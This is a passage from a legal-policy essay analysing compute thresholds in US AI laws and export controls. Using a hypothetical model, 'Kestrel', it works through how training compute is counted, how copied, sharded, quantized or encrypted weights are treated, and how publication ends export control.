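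| BIS proposed rule (2024) | 10^26 in a training run | Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; synthetic data not mentioned | US companies and persons, every quarter | Never finalised |
| Treasury outbound investment rule | 10^25 (10^24 for mainly biological data) to prohibit; 10^23 to notify | Those used to train the system | US investors in Chinese companies | In effect since 2 January 2025; Congress has ordered new regulations |
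| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications; synthetic data not mentioned | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | As in New York, plus audits from 2028 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
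| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Classified level of cyber ability | None | Nobody; developers may volunteer | In effect; framework unpublished |

### Counting the operations

Developers rarely count operations one by one. They usually start from an estimate that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of training operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data.

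The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per weight for each token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each weight by one number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or 2N for N weights. The training algorithm then works backwards from the error in the model's prediction. For each weight, it calculates how the error would change if the weight changed, which it uses to adjust the weight, and how the error would change if the number coming into that weight changed, which it uses to continue back to the earlier layers. Each of these calculations takes another multiplication and addition per weight, so the backward pass takes 4N operations. The total is 6N for each token, and 6ND for D tokens.

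Some models use only part of their weights on each token. For these, N is the number of active parameters.

The estimate works well in practice. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, the same figure Meta published.

The estimate also depends on counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. BIS stated this in its 2024 proposal and called it the industry convention. The state laws include no such statement. Modern chips do both steps in a single instruction, so a developer could argue that they count as one operation, which would halve every total. That argument would probably fail because the convention is well established.

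Suppose that Heron's developer trains a second model, Kestrel, with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 4 × 10^13 tokens. Then

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

and Kestrel is 4 per cent under the line. At that distance, details that engineers normally ignore begin to matter.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the tokens before it, which Kaplan and colleagues include in a fuller version. For a model with the internal dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, trained on passages of about 8,000 tokens, this work adds about 4 per cent. That would put Kestrel at almost exactly 10^26.

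Memory makes a bigger difference. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory on the chips, so developers often discard them and calculate them again when needed. If Kestrel's developer does this for the whole model, it runs a second forward pass for every token, and the total rises from 6ND to 8ND, or 1.28 × 10^26. The recalculation has no effect on what the model learns, so another developer with more memory could arrive at the same weights using 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The state laws refer to the quantity of computing power used in training. On a literal reading, that includes the repeated work, so only one of the two identical files would be a frontier model.

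A compute threshold works here like a rule about antiques, where a perfect replica of a Georgian chair is still not Georgian.

### Crossing the line after the first run

Now suppose the simple count applies and the developer uses 9.6 × 10^25 operations in Kestrel's first run. It then uses another 5 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26.

The count also depends on whether it includes the text a model generates during reinforcement learning. The model first writes its attempts, which takes 2N operations per token, and then learns from them, which takes 6N. If it learns from everything it writes, a quarter of the operations go into writing. Excluding that quarter lowers the later training to 3.75 × 10^24 operations and the total to 9.975 × 10^25, just under the threshold. The state laws count computing "for" reinforcement learning, and the natural reading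 includes the writing, since the method can't work without it.

It is harder to decide whether the computation used to generate synthetic data counts toward the threshold. Suppose the developer has another model of the same size generate 10^13 tokens of training data for Kestrel. This takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 operations, more than all of Kestrel's later training. None of these operations changes Kestrel's weights, and it is doubtful that they are part of a training run or a modification. A developer near the threshold therefore has a reason to generate training data with another model.

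If the total passes 10^26, it does so after 4 × 10^24 of the later training's 5 × 10^24 operations. The weights change a little at that step, as they do at every other. This leaves open whether crossing the threshold creates a new model or gives the existing one a new legal status, as happens to a chair when it becomes old enough to count as an antique.

California's law is unclear on whether modifying a model creates a new one. The counting clause refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that the modified model is a separate one. On that reading, the earlier model's total stays at 9.6 × 10^25, and the later model's total includes that compute plus whatever the modification used. But the law also requires a transparency report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", so a model can apparently be substantially modified and still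 be the same model.

For the transparency report, the two-model reading fits better. The earlier Kestrel was not a frontier model, so the later one must be a new frontier model rather than a modified version of an existing one. The developer must therefore publish a report when releasing it, even if the last step before release was tiny. Later updates need a report only if they are substantial. California's law leaves that judgement largely to large developers, who must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

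The choice also affects the old files. If someone steals the weights saved at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and uses them to injure people, the theft is not a critical safety incident under the two-model reading, because that category covers only the weights of frontier models. Under the one-model reading, Kestrel became a frontier model in later training, and a prosecutor could argue that the old file is a copy of it.

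A developer can also train several versions of a model from the same starting weights. Suppose it makes three versions of Kestrel, for lawyers, programmers and chemists, and spends 2 × 10^24 operations on each. If these are three models, each has a total of 9.8 × 10^25 operations and none is covered. If they are one model in three versions, the total is 1.02 × 10^26 and all three are covered. The counting clause adds up the operations that came before each model, which favours treating them separately, but someone still has to decide what counts as one model before applying the threshold.

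Training compute is harder to calculate when a company fine-tunes a model that another developer trained. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) says the statute seems to require a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to count the original developer's operations. In that case Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. If the original operations don't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could offer models near the frontier with little oversight. Curl would count them but limit the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb, but any covered company that fine-tuned Qwen would still lack a figure it needs for the total, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train the models.

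### Does compute track ability?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the main case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue, as BIS later did, that compute correlates roughly with a model's abilities, and so with its risk, and that a developer can estimate it before training starts. They add that outsiders can check it, for instance against a cloud provider's records, and that a high threshold spares small companies because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it would mean notifying the government and testing the model, and the results would help decide what precautions the model needed.

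The link between training compute and ability rests on experiments like those in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. As parameters and data grew, the loss fell smoothly towards a floor that no amount of training removes. By their published estimates, if a developer divides its compute well between parameters and data, the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^-0.15, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of that loss. Kestrel's extra 5 per cent would remove less than 1 per cent of it, if spent on more of the same training.

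The evidence supports distinguishing a model trained with 10^26 operations from one trained with 10^24, but not distinguishing Kestrel before its later training from Kestrel after it. Any sharp line has this weakness, including speed limits and voting ages. It is tolerable when crossing the line means some paperwork for a developer, but harder to defend when it means needing a licence that the government presumes it will deny, as was the case for most of the world under 4E091.

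Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the far smaller Llama 3 8B easily outperformed a year later. The difference in size somewhat overstates her case, because Llama 3 8B had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but Meta trained it on over four times as much text. By the 6ND estimate, training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. Such a large drop in the compute needed for a better model, within a year, is still a serious problem for a fixed threshold.

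Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace has held since October 2023, what took 10^26 operations then would now take about 4 × 10^24. With a halving time of 14 months it would take about 1.5 × 10^25, and with five months about 5 × 10^23.

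Extending the trend like this may be too simple. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to trace the gains to particular inventions and found that most came from switching to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. That advantage grows with the amount of compute. Developers of small models may therefore have gained much less than the average, which would make a compute threshold somewhat more reliable than the trend implies.

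The experience of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that a compute threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold in the state laws. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 with further training, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics. DeepSeek later put the cost of the further training at about $300,000, roughly 5 per cent of the $5.6 million for V3. In an experimental version, reinforcement learning alone raised the share of correct answers on a difficult mathematics competition from 16 to 71 per cent.

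Kestrel's later training also added about 5 per cent to its training compute. Hoffmann's curve predicts almost no change from that, because it describes the effect of training on more text. DeepSeek's result shows that 5 per cent more compute, used for reinforcement learning, can greatly change what a model can do. The state laws count such training, but they give an operation of reinforcement learning the same weight as any other. Total compute can also fall from one generation to the next. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5.

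Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold is growing. Epoch AI counted over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by June 2025, and estimated that at least one, xAI's Grok 3, was well above 10^26. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer near the frontier and misses more models with the capabilities that first alarmed legislators.

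Hooker suggests a threshold that moves with the models released each year. Kumar and Manning used a similar threshold in their forecast, counting only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and got a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A moving threshold would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would not cover efficient models below it. It could also release a model from control while it was still dangerous, as could 4E091's exclusion for models that open-weight ones had overtaken. A developer would also need to know how much training compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret.

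California has a slower procedure for changing its definition. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The legislature removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and asked for yearly recommendations instead. The first are due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology must consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria, and problems like Kestrel's arise only near the threshold. It does less well on verification, as Qwen shows. The NSA's classified test of ability would do badly on all three.

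A model's ability also depends on how much computing it uses after training, while it answers. DeepSeek's experimental model got 71 per cent of the competition problems right when it answered each once, and 87 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) that extra computing at this stage let a small model beat one 14 times its size on problems the small model could sometimes solve.

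None of the compute thresholds counts the operations performed when a model is run, and it is hard to see how one could, because they depend on the user's budget and don't change the model file. A test of ability has to account for them too. The NSA would get different results if it gave the same model a minute or a week to break into a computer system, so its threshold means little unless the test also fixes how long the model may run.

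## Copies, altered copies and what counts as a transfer

Suppose later training has taken Kestrel past 10^26 operations and a licensing rule covers it. The developer may have hundreds of files of the model, some split up, compressed or encrypted. It needs to know which files contain the controlled weights and when moving them counts as an export. The EAR's general definitions of these movements outlasted 4E091 and matter whenever weights need a licence, for example under an is-informed letter.

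### Exact copies

The EAR control technology as information, so an exact copy of Kestrel's weights has the same classification as the original. It also stays subject to the EAR abroad, just as photocopying an American drawing in Paris still produces American technology.

Copying the weights is not itself regulated. Sending them to a customer in Paris is an export, and the customer may need a separate licence to send them on to Singapore. But the customer can load the weights onto a hundred of its own servers in Paris without any export, reexport or in-country transfer, because the country, the user and the use stay the same.

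Each transfer also has its own time, place and responsible person. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) puts the export "at the time and place of the actual transfer" when a company trains a customer's engineers partly abroad and partly in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) treats a hacker who takes technology from a database, rather than the company that stored it there, as having caused its release. The company could still be liable if, for instance, it conspired with the hacker.

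If someone steals Kestrel's weights from Paris and sends them to Minsk, the thief is the reexporter. The EAR still apply to the stolen copy and every copy made from it, but BIS can do little about people it can't identify or reach.

The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in 2016 that sending an item back to the United States is not a reexport. Unlike a customer who returns a chip, one who returns model weights still has them unless it deletes every copy, and the developer would find that deletion hard to check.

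### Counting chips and counting copies

BIS meant the 2025 rule's country cap (790 million in total processing performance, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s) to limit installed chips, so chips that broke, went missing or left the country would stop counting. If a fire destroyed 1,000 H100s in a Warsaw data centre, Poland could import another 1,000. BIS planned to count chips using the licences it granted, and applicants had to attach a purchase order for the actual number of chips. Companies with approved data centres also had to account for their chips twice a year, under reporting terms reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

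Such a quota would not work for weights. If BIS allowed each country three copies of Kestrel, one dishonest recipient could make a thousand more by the next day, and destroying one of those copies would leave the rest usable. BIS wrote that stolen weights can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

The number of sites that hold copies affects how likely a leak is. Suppose thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of getting the weights from any one site, independently of the others. The yearly chance of a leak is then 1 per cent with one site, about 10 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. Limiting the number of sites is therefore a sensible security measure, although it does not make a leak less serious if one happens.

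A thief also needs enough chips to run a stolen copy. Suppose Kestrel has a trillion weights. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief would need 25 of them just to hold the weights. Chip controls therefore still have some effect after a leak, unless the thief can make the file smaller.

### Different files, same behaviour

Converting Kestrel from one file format to another rearranges the bytes but leaves every weight unchanged. An investigator searching for the file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from all its bytes, would miss the converted copy. Few people would call that copy a different model, though, because it contains the same learned values, produced by the same training.

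An engineer can also change a model's weights without changing what it does. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so the engineer can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match. In most current language models, the engineer can also double all the weights in certain matrices and halve those in the matrices that follow, and the two changes cancel out. Under the strictest criterion of identity, which requires the same number in every position, the result would be a new model. That criterion wouldn't work for an export rule, since anyone could evade it in minutes.

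### Shards

Developers routinely split large models into pieces called shards, partly because no single chip can hold the whole model. Kestrel splits into 400 files of 5 gigabytes each, and no single file is enough to run the model.

Under the wording of 4E091, one shard was probably still a controlled item. BIS defined a parameter as any value learned in training, and a 5-gigabyte shard contains 2.5 billion of them. Taken literally, the definition also covers a single weight, though nobody would want to require a licence for sending one number. BIS did not say how many weights a file had to contain to be controlled.

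Exempting useless pieces would be worse, because an exporter could then send all 400 shards in separate, harmless shipments. The recipient might not need all of them. Andrey Gromov and colleagues found in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) that they could remove up to about half the layers of some open-weight models, with a little further training to repair the damage, before scores on question-answering benchmarks fell much. If the shards are divided by layer, somewhat more than half of Kestrel's might be enough for a useful model. It seems better to control every shard and trust officials to ignore an email containing a single weight.

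### Pruning and quantization

Pruning sets many of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less memory or runs faster. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed half the weights of a 175-billion-weight model without retraining it, and the model predicted text about as well as before.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from sixteen bits to four reduces the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16. In one common scheme, the engineer divides the weights into groups of 32, gives each group a scale, and stores each weight as a whole-number multiple of that scale. With a scale of 0.005, a weight of 0.0137 is stored as 3, because 3 × 0.005 = 0.015 is the nearest multiple, and a weight of 0.0021 is stored as 0. Hardly any weight keeps its exact value. Kestrel shrinks from 2 terabytes to half a terabyte, plus about 60 gigabytes for the scales,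 and just fits in the memory of one server with eight H100s.

Such heavy rounding does little damage to a model's performance. Eldar Kurtic and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models for *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (2024). Models in an 8-bit floating-point format performed practically as well as the originals, and models with 4-bit weights came close. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), Ruikang Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models, in which small errors could build up over a long chain of steps. They found that 4-bit weights could still be practically lossless, but that more aggressive quantization carried a significant risk of lower accuracy. The losses depended on model size and task difficulty.

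Some developers now train models to tolerate rounding and publish the weights already rounded. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model with most of its weights stored at 4 bits. The company reported benchmark results at that precision. The published files take up about 600 gigabytes.

Average scores can hide changes that matter for security. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues studied "unlearning", further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge remained at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantization. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that they often rounded to the same values as the weights from before unlearning. If Kestrel's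 developer had used such a method to remove knowledge about growing pathogens, the compressed copy might be more dangerous than the original.

### Learned values or training history

BIS defines a parameter as a value learned in training, which fits the 4-bit copy poorly. Training produced a weight of 0.0137, and rounding changed it to 0.015. An exporter's lawyer could argue that the file contains almost no learned values.

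That argument would probably have failed. The rounded numbers are still the weights of a model, and 4E091 covered models based on the number of operations used to train them. Quantization doesn't change the 1.01 × 10^26 operations used to train Kestrel. BIS's rule on foreign-made weights also had a note that included items modified by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". BIS described no such note for the main entry, so an American exporter could have argued that BIS knew how to include quantized copies and had chosen not to, but more likely BIS thought it was obvious that the main entry covered them.

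Training history gives the better answer here, but it also covers useless files. If an engineer crudely rounded Kestrel to one bit per weight, the model would produce gibberish, yet its training history would be the same. It isn't clear that 4E091's exclusion for outclassed models would have released this file. In the preamble, BIS excluded closed models that were "less powerful" than the best open-weight model, which the ruined copy certainly is. But the note to the entry excluded models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, and the ruined copy was trained with as many operations as the original.

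Controlling ruined weight files does little harm, since few people want to export them. Exempting them would be riskier, because an exporter could add a random number to every weight, send the useless result, and later send the list of random numbers for the recipient to subtract.

A more serious weakness is that the file doesn't show its training history. An investigator can compare a seized copy with the original weights, but only if the developer hands them over. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and the tests correctly identified all the related pairs among 21 open-weight models. Such a comparison would show only where the copy came from, not how many operations its training took.

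### Storage, transit and encryption

Under § 734.13 of the EAR, sending weights out of the United States is an export even if the developer sends them to a server it rents and nobody opens the file. If the weights only pass through a country on the way, the export is to the destination country. A developer who sends weights from Virginia through a server in Ireland to a customer in Brazil has exported them to Brazil.

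Encryption can change this. Under § 734.18, BIS does not treat sending or storing technology as an export, reexport or transfer if four conditions hold:

- The technology is unclassified.
- It is encrypted end to end.
- The encryption meets a federal standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

"End to end" means the data stays encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, and no third party gets the key. The sender and recipient can be the same person. The law firm Pillsbury explains that companies can therefore keep controlled technology on cloud servers in most countries without exporting it. Data travelling over the internet does not count as stored, so an encrypted transfer to Seoul would not lose the exemption by crossing a Chinese network.

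Kestrel's developer could thus keep an encrypted backup in India, with the key in Virginia, without exporting anything. In the 2025 rule, BIS wanted advanced weights stored abroad only in guarded, windowless server rooms, but it left § 734.18 unchanged, so those conditions apparently didn't apply to an encrypted backup. Exempting the backup is defensible, because someone who stole the 2-terabyte file without the key couldn't read the weights.

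However, the developer would normally have to decrypt the weights in India to serve customers from there. Under the EAR, anyone who uses a key or password to release technology to a person needs the same authorisation as for exporting it to that person. Anyone who hands over a key knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release also needs that authorisation. These provisions also cover an exporter who adds random numbers to the weights, since the list of those numbers is in effect a key. The provision on handing over keys would apply even if weights counted as object code, because BIS expressly included object code in it.

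But both provisions depend on a release to a person, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough. Suppose the developer's own software automatically decrypts Kestrel on a server in India, and no foreign person ever opens the file. The weights were encrypted throughout the transfer, and the developer was both sender and recipient. Read literally, the rules treat this as neither an export nor a release, even though a working copy of the model is running in India. BIS would probably reply that § 734.18 protects weights only while they are encrypted, and that without that protection the developer has sent them abroad. That seems the better reading, but the text leaves the question open.

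### The comparison with blueprints

A lawyer could reasonably object that little of this is new. Officials have controlled blueprints for decades, even though they are easy to photocopy. A controlled drawing remains controlled if someone scans it, tears it in half or converts its measurements from millimetres to inches.

Foreign technology usually falls outside the EAR if its share of controlled American content is small enough. BIS does not allow this exemption for certain jet-engine technology once someone abroad has "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" it. Software is an even closer comparison to model weights, because people can copy a program instantly and run the copy. Recompiling a controlled program for a different processor changes most of its bytes, but an exporter would be unlikely to avoid the controls by calling the result a new program.

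The objection holds for exact copies and changes of format, and mostly holds for shards and encryption, but it is weaker for quantization. An engineer can compare two drawings, see that they describe the same turbine blade and point to the dimensions that matter, but nobody can do this with two files of weights. Investigators have to rely on training records, statistical comparisons or the behaviour of the running models, and these can conflict. For example, if knowledge removed from the original reappears in a quantized copy, the two have the same training history but differ in exactly the behaviour that worries the government.

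Stolen weights are also easier to use than most stolen blueprints. A thief with a drawing of a turbine blade still needs the right alloys, a foundry and skilled workers, and a government can control some of those separately. Using Kestrel's weights takes mainly chips, and quantization cuts the number of H100s needed to hold the weights from 25 to eight.

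## Published weights and the change in legal status

If Kestrel's developer posts the weights on a public website, the EAR stop applying to both the posted copy and the identical copy on its servers in Virginia. The developer may have needed a licence that morning to send the weights to one hospital in Warsaw, but by the afternoon it can send them without one.

### The test of publication

The EAR's definition, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers unclassified technology or software that someone has made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include a subscription that anyone can buy, a copy in a public library, unlimited distribution at a conference, and posting on a public website. The definition also covers a manuscript or computer-readable dataset that an author sends to reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental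 research, provided the author intends to make it public if it is accepted.

Published technology is not subject to the EAR. Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 restated this exclusion for model weights and extended it, within limits, to published models that had been trained further.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, every copy leaves control at once, including old backups, because the developer has published information, a type in the sense used earlier. Chips cannot leave control this way. A company that gave away a thousand H100s would still need a licence to export the next one.

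A developer may therefore need permission to sell one copy of its weights abroad but not to give copies to everybody. This gap is less serious than it sounds, because companies that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training rarely want to give the result away. But a developer that can't get a licence has less to lose by publishing. An is-informed letter covers only items subject to the EAR, so on a literal reading a developer could escape one by posting the weights. *Fable & Mythos, Export Control, and the Case for Openness* (2026), by the French open-source consultancy inno3, makes a similar point about the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. It argues that a complete, freely accessible model without prior access control is in principle outside the EAR, and so beyond the reach of such orders.

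The government could not easily close this gap by classifying the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that "unclassified" in the definition refers to Executive Order 13526, which covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. A private company's weights would not normally qualify. BIS could instead amend § 734.7, as it has done for two other kinds of file.

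### A line that moved with other companies' releases

4E091 also excluded closed models that open ones had overtaken. The preamble and the regulation describe this second exclusion differently, and the difference matters.

In the preamble, BIS said it would not require a licence for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". Note 2 to the entry, however, sets the threshold in training operations. It excludes any model trained with fewer operations than it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. Capability is measured by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

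Suppose another company publishes an open-weight model, Osprey, and matching it with the best published methods would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Training Kestrel took 1.01 × 10^26, so Note 2 releases it from control. If Kestrel's developer used secret methods and Kestrel is clearly better than Osprey, Note 2 still releases it, but the preamble's wording would keep it under control. If a rival inefficiently used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model that scores below Osprey, the preamble's wording would release that model but Note 2 would not.

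A further sentence in Note 2 keeps the threshold from falling as algorithms improve. If a new published method could match Osprey with 8 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would stay at 1.5 × 10^26. Without that sentence, the new method would bring Kestrel back under control. The threshold can therefore only rise. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the scale as floating upwards with published models.

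The threshold would not have risen far if open-weight developers were efficient. Suppose Osprey's developer had trained it with 5 × 10^25 operations and explained how. Matching it would take no more than 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 at which 4E091 began, so Note 2 would release nothing. A closed model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would need a licence even if Osprey beat it on every test. The less compute open-weight developers needed to catch up, the fewer closed models Note 2 would release, and BIS can't have intended that. The preamble's version fits much better with BIS's reasoning that nobody has an incentive to steal a closed model when a stronger one is free.

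Even that reasoning applies only to general ability. A closed model might score below Osprey overall but be better at designing pathogens, and anyone who wanted it for that purpose would still have good reason to steal it.

Both versions make the legal status of a file depend on the actions of people outside the company that owns it. A release of weights in Hangzhou could end the controls on an American company's weights overnight, without any action by the company. The company would have to notice the release before it could use its new freedom to export.

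### Why BIS left open weights alone

BIS exempted open-weight models in January 2025 partly because it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models. It also thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for now. Small research groups could study the safety of open models and work on defences against cyberattacks, and governments could examine the risks directly. Small companies could build products that the leading laboratories lacked the expertise to make. BIS gave the example of translation software, where many of the best applications came from small firms using open weights.

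Executive Order 14110 asked the Commerce Department to study open model weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024. It advised against restricting open weights at that point and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later cited the report in support of its own policy of not restricting them. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to NTIA's inquiry, argued that the distinction between open and closed models is somewhat arbitrary and that the First Amendment limits the government's power over publication.

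*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the exemption to the impracticality of enforcing any control once weights are public.

The capability gap between open and closed models is the BIS reason that has weakened most. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Hedlin adds that the general gap is narrowing and that most of the capable open models, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, are Chinese. If 4E091 had been enforced in 2026, it would have protected a lead of perhaps half a year in cyber capabilities, about half the 12 months that BIS had in mind when it set one of its chip allowances.

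It is less clear whether any open-weight model has passed 10^26 operations, because developers often don't publish their training compute. They may not need to pass it to compete with frontier models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND estimate. A model with that many active parameters would need about 520 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Open-weight developers have come close to the frontier largely by being efficient, and Note 2 releases nothing in that case.

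### Leaks, licences, registration and withdrawal

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. No export rule for weights existed then, but the episode shows how quickly a controlled release can become public, and how hard it can be to tell whether it has.

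A thief could post Kestrel's weights in the same way. The definition requires that the weights be available to the public but does not specify who must make them available. After the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the current definition in June 2015, a commenter noted that it did not appear to cover information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The agency agreed in its final rule a year later, and replied only that other laws and regulations address such cases.

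Under a literal reading of the rule, posting the stolen Kestrel weights takes them out of the EAR, including the developer's own copy and any copy downloaded by a student in Paris. The thief has still broken other laws, and has arguably exported the weights without a licence by posting them. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen the weights could let its country's companies use them free of EAR restrictions by posting them, which is a good reason to reject the literal reading. But rejecting it would leave thousands of people holding controlled technology without knowing it, and they could break American law by forwarding a file that anyone can find with a search engine. In 2015 the State Department proposed a stricter definition for its own arms-export rules, under which an unauthorised release would not have put data in the public domain. The Commerce rule has no such provision.

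A leak could also have raised the threshold in Note 2. If stolen weights count as published, and Kestrel is now the most advanced published model, the theft of one company's weights might release its competitors' weaker models from control.

Meta's later Llama licences let users pass the weights on but require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The weights are probably still published, because that requirement restricts use, and § 734.7 concerns restrictions on further dissemination. A licence that forbids recipients to share the files at all seems to restrict dissemination, but a developer could argue that the clause only repeats what copyright law provides. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that copyright is not one of the relevant restrictions. Novels, for example, are published even though copyright forbids buyers to make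 copies for friends. The argument is weaker for weights, because it isn't settled that copyright protects them, and without copyright the clause is an extra restriction imposed by contract.

Price seems to matter less than it once did. Under older guidance in *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a technical handbook that cost $500 to publish and sold for $15,000 remained subject to the EAR because its price exceeded the cost of reproduction and distribution. The current definition refers to subscriptions open to any individual who wants to buy and sets no price limit. A developer could perhaps charge a great deal for its weights and they would still count as published, as long as it sold them to anyone who wanted them and let buyers share them, though few would buy at a high price once the first customer could post the file.

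Suppose the developer gives Kestrel to a thousand registered researchers. Whether the weights are published depends on whether anyone can register, not on how many people do. A thesis in a university library is published even if nobody has ever borrowed it. Registration that automatically approves every applicant is close to an open subscription. But if a committee picks the thousand researchers, the access is private, and each transfer abroad may be an export.

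There is one exception. A developer that plans to release the weights publicly once a journal accepts the accompanying paper may be able to send them first to researchers doing fundamental research, under the provision for manuscripts and datasets. The provision doesn't cover a developer that plans to keep the model closed. Since the same thousand people might receive the same file in both cases, an official would have to infer the developer's intention from its emails and announcements.

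In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model, WizardLM-2, and withdrew it within about a day, saying that they had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already copied and reposted the weights. Under § 734.7 technology is published when someone "has" made it available, and the section contains no provision for reversing publication. That seems right for WizardLM-2, because if taking down the original page restored control, everyone who had lawfully downloaded the file would be holding a controlled item.

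It seems less right where nobody made a copy. A developer could post Kestrel at an obscure address for an hour, delete it and then sell the weights abroad as published technology. Commenters on the 2015 draft warned the Bureau of Industry and Security about this kind of scheme. One called internet posting a "loophole" because the site may be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time, and another warned of deliberate abuse. The agency answered in the final rule that technology published as the section provides is not subject to the EAR. It could still argue in a particular case that posting weights at a secret address for an hour did not make them available to the public, and a court would probably be sympathetic.

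### The book and the disk

Encryption software raised many of these questions in the 1990s. In 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department, which then controlled encryption exports, about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. The department told him that the book was in the public domain and free to export. When he asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, the department classified the disk as a munition that needed a licence.

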